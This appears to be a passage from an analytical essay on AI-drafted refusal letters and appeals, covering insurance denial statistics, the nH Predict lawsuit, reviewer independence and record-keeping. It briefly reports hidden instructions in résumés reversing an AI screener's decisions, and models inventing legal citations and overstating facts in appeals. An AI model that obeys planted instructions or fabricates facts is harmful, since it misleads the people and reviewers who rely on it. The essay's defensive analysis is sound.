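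Suppose letters with minority names contain an average of 0.30 fewer usable facts, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.19 to 0.41, and the placebo gap is 0.02. The auditor can conclude that, with this model and prompt, minority names remove about three usable facts from every ten letters. The result wouldn't show whether the lender's decisions were fair, because the audit never varied them. Names also suggest class and nationality, so it wouldn't prove that the model reacted to ethnicity alone. It also wouldn't show which applicants lost a fact, or whether anyone gave up an appeal because a fact was missing.

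The lender can act before settling those points. If the letters without names contain as many usable facts as the fuller ones, it can stop giving names to the model and send new letters to everyone who still has time to appeal.

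## Handling the challenge once it is made

Someone who gets an accurate letter still has to make the challenge, reach someone who can consider it and persuade them to change the result. The letter can help or hinder at each step. US health insurance is the best place to follow this process because insurers must publish some figures on appeals. Those figures don't show whether software made the decision or wrote the letter, so they can't be used to isolate the effect of AI.

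### From the letter to the appeal

The Commonwealth Fund's *How Health Insurance Coverage Denials Affect Americans* reports a 2025 survey that included 4,589 working-age Americans with private insurance. In the previous year, 21 per cent of them had an insurer refuse coverage for care that a doctor had recommended for them or a family member. Only about half appealed. Many of the rest thought an appeal would make no difference, and many doubted they had the right to appeal or didn't know whom to contact. A letter can fix the last two problems by telling patients that they have the right to appeal and which office to contact. To fix the first, it has to explain enough about the decision for patients to see whether the refusal might be wrong.

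Among people who challenged a refusal made before treatment, 30 per cent got the care approved, a quarter got approval for a different kind of care, and a third got another refusal. Nearly 80 per cent of those who received an answer waited at least two weeks for it.

Insurers' own counts look very different. *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), by the health policy organisation KFF, analyses plans sold on HealthCare.gov, the federal insurance marketplace. Insurers denied about 85 million in-network claims, and patients formally appealed at least 262,982 of them, or 0.3 per cent. The survey counts people, who may have had several claims denied and may regard a few phone calls as an appeal. The insurers' rate is the number of formal appeals as a share of all denied claims, including duplicates and claims with missing information.

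The reason an insurer gives for a denial can also affect whether the patient can appeal to an outside reviewer. According to the Commonwealth Fund, federal rules allow outside review only of denials based on medical necessity. In KFF's data, medical necessity made up 5 per cent of the reasons for denial, administrative reasons 25 per cent and "other" 36 per cent. These are the categories insurers report to the government, and their letters to patients may be more specific. But if a letter describes a medical judgment as a paperwork problem, the patient could miss out on both the true reason and an independent review.

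The figures are fuller for *prior authorisation*, where the insurer must approve care before the patient receives it. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) counts 4.1 million full or partial denials in Medicare Advantage plans. In *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), the HHS Office of Inspector General, the health department's watchdog, examined one month of requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities, which provide short-term nursing and therapy.

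| Type of denial | Appealed (%) | Appeals that succeeded at least in part (%) | Successful appeals as a share of all denials (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketplace claims, 2024 | 0.3 | about 35 | 0.1 |
| Medicare Advantage prior authorisation, 2024 | 11.5 | 80.7 | 9.3 |
| Medicare Advantage nursing-facility admission, June 2024 | 18 | 95 | 17 |

(The marketplace success rate is approximate because KFF says insurers upheld 66 per cent of denials on appeal, while the totals it prints work out at 63 per cent.)

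The newest figures, in KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), show how often the largest insurers reversed denials of standard requests on appeal in 2025. They reversed 67 per cent of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, 47 per cent in Medicaid managed care, which serves people on low incomes, and 43 per cent in the federal marketplace. In Medicare Advantage, any denial that the insurer upholds goes automatically to an independent body. The inspector general has suggested that this gives insurers a reason to review the first appeal more carefully. If so, reversal rates depend partly on whether an independent body will review the insurer's decision.

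### Why the reversal rate is not the error rate

It is tempting to conclude that 80.7 per cent of Medicare Advantage denials were wrong. But people who appeal are not a random sample. They, or their doctors, tend to be the ones with strong evidence. If every reversal corrects a mistake and every upheld denial was right, then

error rate = a × r + (1 − a) × u

The share of denials that were wrong is ar + (1 − a)u, where a is the share of denials that people appeal, r is the share of appeals that succeed, and u is the share of unappealed denials that were wrong. With the 2024 figures, this gives 9.3 per cent plus 88.5 per cent of u. Appeal statistics alone can't determine u, so the error rate could be anywhere from 9 per cent, if none of the unappealed denials were wrong, to 98 per cent, if all of them were.

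Reviewing a random sample of denials can show how often they are wrong, including those that nobody appeals. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) reports an expert review of 250 prior authorisation denials that 15 large insurers issued in one week of June 2019. It estimates that 13 per cent of such denials were for requests that met Medicare's coverage rules. According to KFF, patients and doctors appealed 7.5 per cent of denials in 2019 and won more than 80 per cent of those appeals.

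Together, the two sources give a rough picture of 1,000 denials. People appeal 75 of them and win 60. If 130 of the 1,000 were wrong, including the 60 that were reversed, the other 70 wrong denials are among the 925 that nobody appealed. The reversal rate is then 80 per cent, the error rate is 13 per cent, and more wrongly refused patients don't appeal than win. The number who don't appeal may be higher than 70, because some reversals rest on documents the insurer hadn't seen, and those denials may have been correct on the original file.

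The 2022 report also found letters in which insurers told patients that their requests lacked documentation, when the records already in the file were enough. Patients who believe such a letter spend time collecting papers. If they can see the file, they can reply that the insurer already has the records it needs.

### The litigation over nH Predict

The best-known American lawsuit over algorithmic denials depends partly on this arithmetic. It concerns nH Predict, a tool owned by naviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth. The tool estimates how many days of care a patient will need after leaving hospital by comparing the patient with a database of past patients. It is not a language model. The family of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man who broke his leg and ankle in 2022, and other plaintiffs sued in November 2023. They allege in their complaint, quoted in AGG's *UnitedHealthcare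 Must Face State Law Claims in Class Action Suit*, that UnitedHealth used AI "in place of real medical professionals".

Potter (2026) explains in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* that the complaint bases the 90 per cent error rate often reported in news stories about the tool on the share of appealed denials that were reversed. The complaint also alleges that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed. If both numbers are right, 18 in every 10,000 denials were reversed on appeal, and one can infer almost nothing from them about the 9,980 that nobody appealed.

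Official data don't settle the matter either. The inspector general found that naviHealth handled half of all requests for nursing-facility admission in June 2024 and denied 14 per cent of them, compared with 11 per cent where insurers handled requests themselves. Insurers reversed 97 per cent of the naviHealth denials that patients appealed. But these were decisions about admission, whereas Lokken's family objects that the insurer stopped paying during his stay. NaviHealth also denied 73 per cent of requests for long-term acute care hospitals and 68 per cent for inpatient rehabilitation, according to Becker's (*Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*). UnitedHealth has given evidence that it doesn't use nH Predict for either kind of facility, so naviHealth's high denial rates can't simply be attributed to the tool.

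The court has not decided whether nH Predict made coverage decisions or whether its predictions were wrong. UnitedHealth calls the idea that nH Predict makes coverage decisions a "faulty premise". A judge dismissed several of the legal claims because federal law overrides them, but allowed those for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith to continue. The remaining claims depend on whether UnitedHealth kept a promise in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide insurance claims.

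The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) of 9 March set out what UnitedHealth must disclose:

| Subject | Must produce | Need not produce |
|---|---|---|
| The tool | Documents on its design, goals, approval and use, and the names of the people who developed it | Its data, rules, source code and underlying medical guidelines |
| Staff | Names of those who decided to end coverage for 300 potential class members; evaluation, pay and discipline records for staff who recommend care after hospital | Disciplinary records of all naviHealth employees |
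| Money | Documents on buying naviHealth to handle these claims, and on any projected savings | General revenue and profit figures |
| Oversight | Its AI review board's documents on nH Predict, and government investigations of AI use in these claims | Internal investigations of other algorithms |

The magistrate judge also cited a Senate report's finding that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. She cited it to explain why older documents were relevant. Because UnitedHealth began using the company and its software together, the software's effect on the denial rate can't be separated from naviHealth's.

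The disclosed documents could show what staff were told about the tool and whether the company designed it to replace physicians' decisions, which is the evidence required for the contract claims. They won't let anyone rerun the tool on Lokken's details. A patient who wanted to prove that the prediction itself was wrong would need much of what the order leaves out.

Under the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask to sue on behalf of all affected members, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. In August 2026 the two sides were arguing about money, with the plaintiffs claiming in their *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) that members overpaid for their insurance because they didn't get the review they had been promised. UnitedHealth wants to add a defence based on the filed-rate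 doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices filed with a regulator, but the plaintiffs say it is too late.

### What makes a review more than a formality

Becker's reports that UnitedHealth reversed 99.7 per cent of the nursing-facility denials that were appealed. Its reviewers may have corrected bad first decisions, patients may have sent in missing documents, or the company may have given way to almost anyone who complained, which would take no more judgment than upholding every denial. One man in the Commonwealth Fund's focus groups suspected the last of these, saying that insurers seem to deny first and "see whether or not you'll actually fight them on it".

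A real review needs someone with the power to reverse the decision, the expertise to disagree with it, and access to the whole file, including anything the affected person has added. The reviewer also needs time to read that file. Potter describes a separate lawsuit alleging that doctors at the insurer Cigna denied claims in batches at about one a second, which would leave no time to open a file.

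Reviewers must also be able to disagree without fear of punishment. Potter reports that naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1 per cent of the days the algorithm had projected, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. If that is accurate, those employees could have had full formal authority to depart from the projection but little practical freedom to use it. The evaluation and discipline records that the court ordered should help establish what happened.

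A decision-maker can measure whether its reviewers exercise judgment by including cases with known answers in their work. Suppose two reviewers each receive 100 wrong refusals and 100 correct ones. The first reverses 70 of the wrong refusals and 10 of the correct ones, while the second reverses 40 of each. Both have a reversal rate of 40 per cent, but only the first can tell wrong refusals from correct ones.

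Whether a reviewer reads the case file or the model's explanation first probably matters too. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read X-rays with help from an AI tool. Those who recorded their own provisional findings first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right. The Eurovision experiment also suggests that order matters, since people who had already given an answer seldom switched. Neither study compared appeal reviewers who read a model's explanation before the file with reviewers who read it afterwards.

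Reading the file before the refusal letter seems likely to weaken the influence of the letter's explanation, which is a loss when the explanation is right. This still looks worthwhile for appeals, because the person has already given a reason to doubt the first decision and the reviewer is supposed to give a second opinion. The reviewer can read the file and the appeal, write down a provisional result, and only then open the letter. Noting any changes made after that would show how much the letter influenced the outcome. An organisation with enough appeals could supply the missing comparison between reading the file first and reading the letter first by assigning the order at random and including cases with known answers.

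### Appeals written with a language model

Affected people can also use language models to put a refusal into plain words, find the deadline or draft the appeal. KFF notes that AI tools may help patients and doctors to appeal, but the federal data it analyses don't record who used one, so they can't show whether such appeals succeed more often. Even if users did succeed more often, the tool might not be the reason, since people who seek one out may also be more persistent or have better evidence.

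Appeals did not obviously surge in the early years of chatbots. People appealed 11.7 per cent of Medicare Advantage denials in 2023 and 11.5 per cent in 2024. Models have improved a great deal since then, but the 2025 figures can't show whether the share has risen, because the new rules don't require insurers to publish the number of appeals. If patients appealed one more in every hundred denied marketplace claims, insurers would receive about 850,000 extra appeals a year, more than three times the present total.

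Easier appeals would also change what the reversal rate means. In the example of 1,000 denials, 75 people appeal and 60 win. Suppose chatbots lead another 75 people to appeal, chosen at random from those who would not otherwise have appealed. About 6 of them have good cases. Even if the reviewers make no mistakes, the reversal rate falls from 80 to 44 per cent. About 6 more wrongly refused patients win, but an insurer might cite the lower rate as proof that AI-written appeals are frivolous. Reviewers also have to read about 69 more appeals that fail.

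A chatbot can't draft a good appeal from a letter that leaves out the real reason for the decision. The borrower whose lender still counted a repaid car loan might upload a letter that gives her short credit history as the reason. The model would probably write a fluent appeal about her credit history, and the lender would reject it. If she first asks the lender for her data and uploads that too, the model can compare the listed debts with her bank statements and may find that the repaid car loan is still listed. If she has only the letter, the model can help most by drafting the request for her data.

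Models also add errors. They may apply the deadline for one type of insurance to another, overstate symptoms or cite medical studies that don't exist. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal court in New York fined two lawyers and their firm over a brief citing decisions that ChatGPT had invented. A patient appealing alone is less able than a lawyer to catch such errors, and one false claim can discredit a good case. Reviewers should check the facts that matter to the outcome and disregard the rest, instead of rejecting an appeal because part of it is wrong.

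The wording of a challenge shouldn't decide its result. After his insurer refused to cover physical therapy, the man in the focus group planned to ask his therapist to "reword it and make a better case for me". If a new version wins with the same facts, the insurer is rewarding writing skill. Language models could spread that skill more evenly, but it would be fairer for the reviewer to work from the file. Recording whether each reversal rested on a new fact, a corrected error or a different judgment of the same evidence would show how often rewording works. It would also help regulators tell how many reversals reflect mistakes in the first decision.

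### When a model decides the appeal

An organisation facing many more appeals will be tempted to let a model decide them. If it uses the model that made the first decision, the appeal may repeat the mistake. Running the model again corrects errors caused by chance variation, but many errors are systematic. In one study, a language model gave invalid counterfactuals however the researchers worded the task, and most of these errors were systematic. A different model may help, but models with similar training can make the same errors.

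Software can grant some simple appeals without human review. If a lender's rules would approve the borrower once her repaid loan comes off the file, software can verify the receipt, rerun the rules and reverse the refusal. But software can't take into account a relevant fact that it wasn't designed to handle, so it makes sense to send every appeal it doesn't grant to a person. Canada's visitor-visa system handles first decisions in much the same way. Where the GDPR's right to human intervention applies, a second automated refusal would not satisfy it.

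People may also try to manipulate a model that reviews appeals. The study of AI résumé screening found that instructions hidden in a résumé could reverse a decision. A decision-maker can test for the subtler influence of writing style by having someone rewrite an appeal without changing its facts. If the rewritten version changes the result more often than rerunning the original does, the model is responding to style.

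A human reviewer may instead decide the appeal and have a model draft the reply. As with the first letter, the reviewer should record the reasons for the decision before the model starts drafting. The reply should also answer each point in the appeal, because if it repeats the first letter, the person can't tell whether anyone read her appeal.

### The records a challenge depends on

A reviewer can do little of this if the decision-maker has kept only the final letter and deleted the rest, as Canada's immigration department did with its Chinook notes. For each decision, the file should contain the following:

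| Record | What it allows a reviewer to establish |
|---|---|
| The inputs as they stood on the day, with sources and anything the system fetched through a tool | Whether the decision rested on a wrong or outdated fact |
| The version and settings of the decision system and of the explainer, with any rules and thresholds | Whether a rerun with corrected facts gives a different result |
| The full prompt, including standing instructions | Whether the explainer knew the real grounds, and whether anyone asked it to discourage an appeal |
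| Every draft, including those that staff rejected | Whether someone chose among several explanations |
| The edits, with names and times | Whether a person corrected the text or signed it unread |
| The official's own grounds, dated before the first draft | Whether the letter gives the official's reasons or the model's |
| The appeal reviewer's provisional decision, final decision and reasons | Whether the review added anything |

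When a record was written matters as much as its contents. A note of the official's grounds is much weaker evidence if the official could have copied it from the model's draft afterwards. An edit history that shows no changes can also mislead, since the official may have read the draft carefully and found nothing to change.

A version number is useful only while the model still runs. Developers withdraw old models, so a decision-maker that rents one should keep a copy if its contract allows. If not, it should run the tests a challenge is likely to require, such as removing each main reason in turn, and save the results before the model is withdrawn. A newer model's answer can't show what the old one would have done.

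These files hold medical and financial details, which is a reason to restrict access and eventually delete them. But they have to be kept until the last deadline for a challenge has passed, and longer if a dispute is under way. Lokken, for example, broke his leg in 2022, the court has ordered documents going back to 2017, and a trial is unlikely before December 2027.
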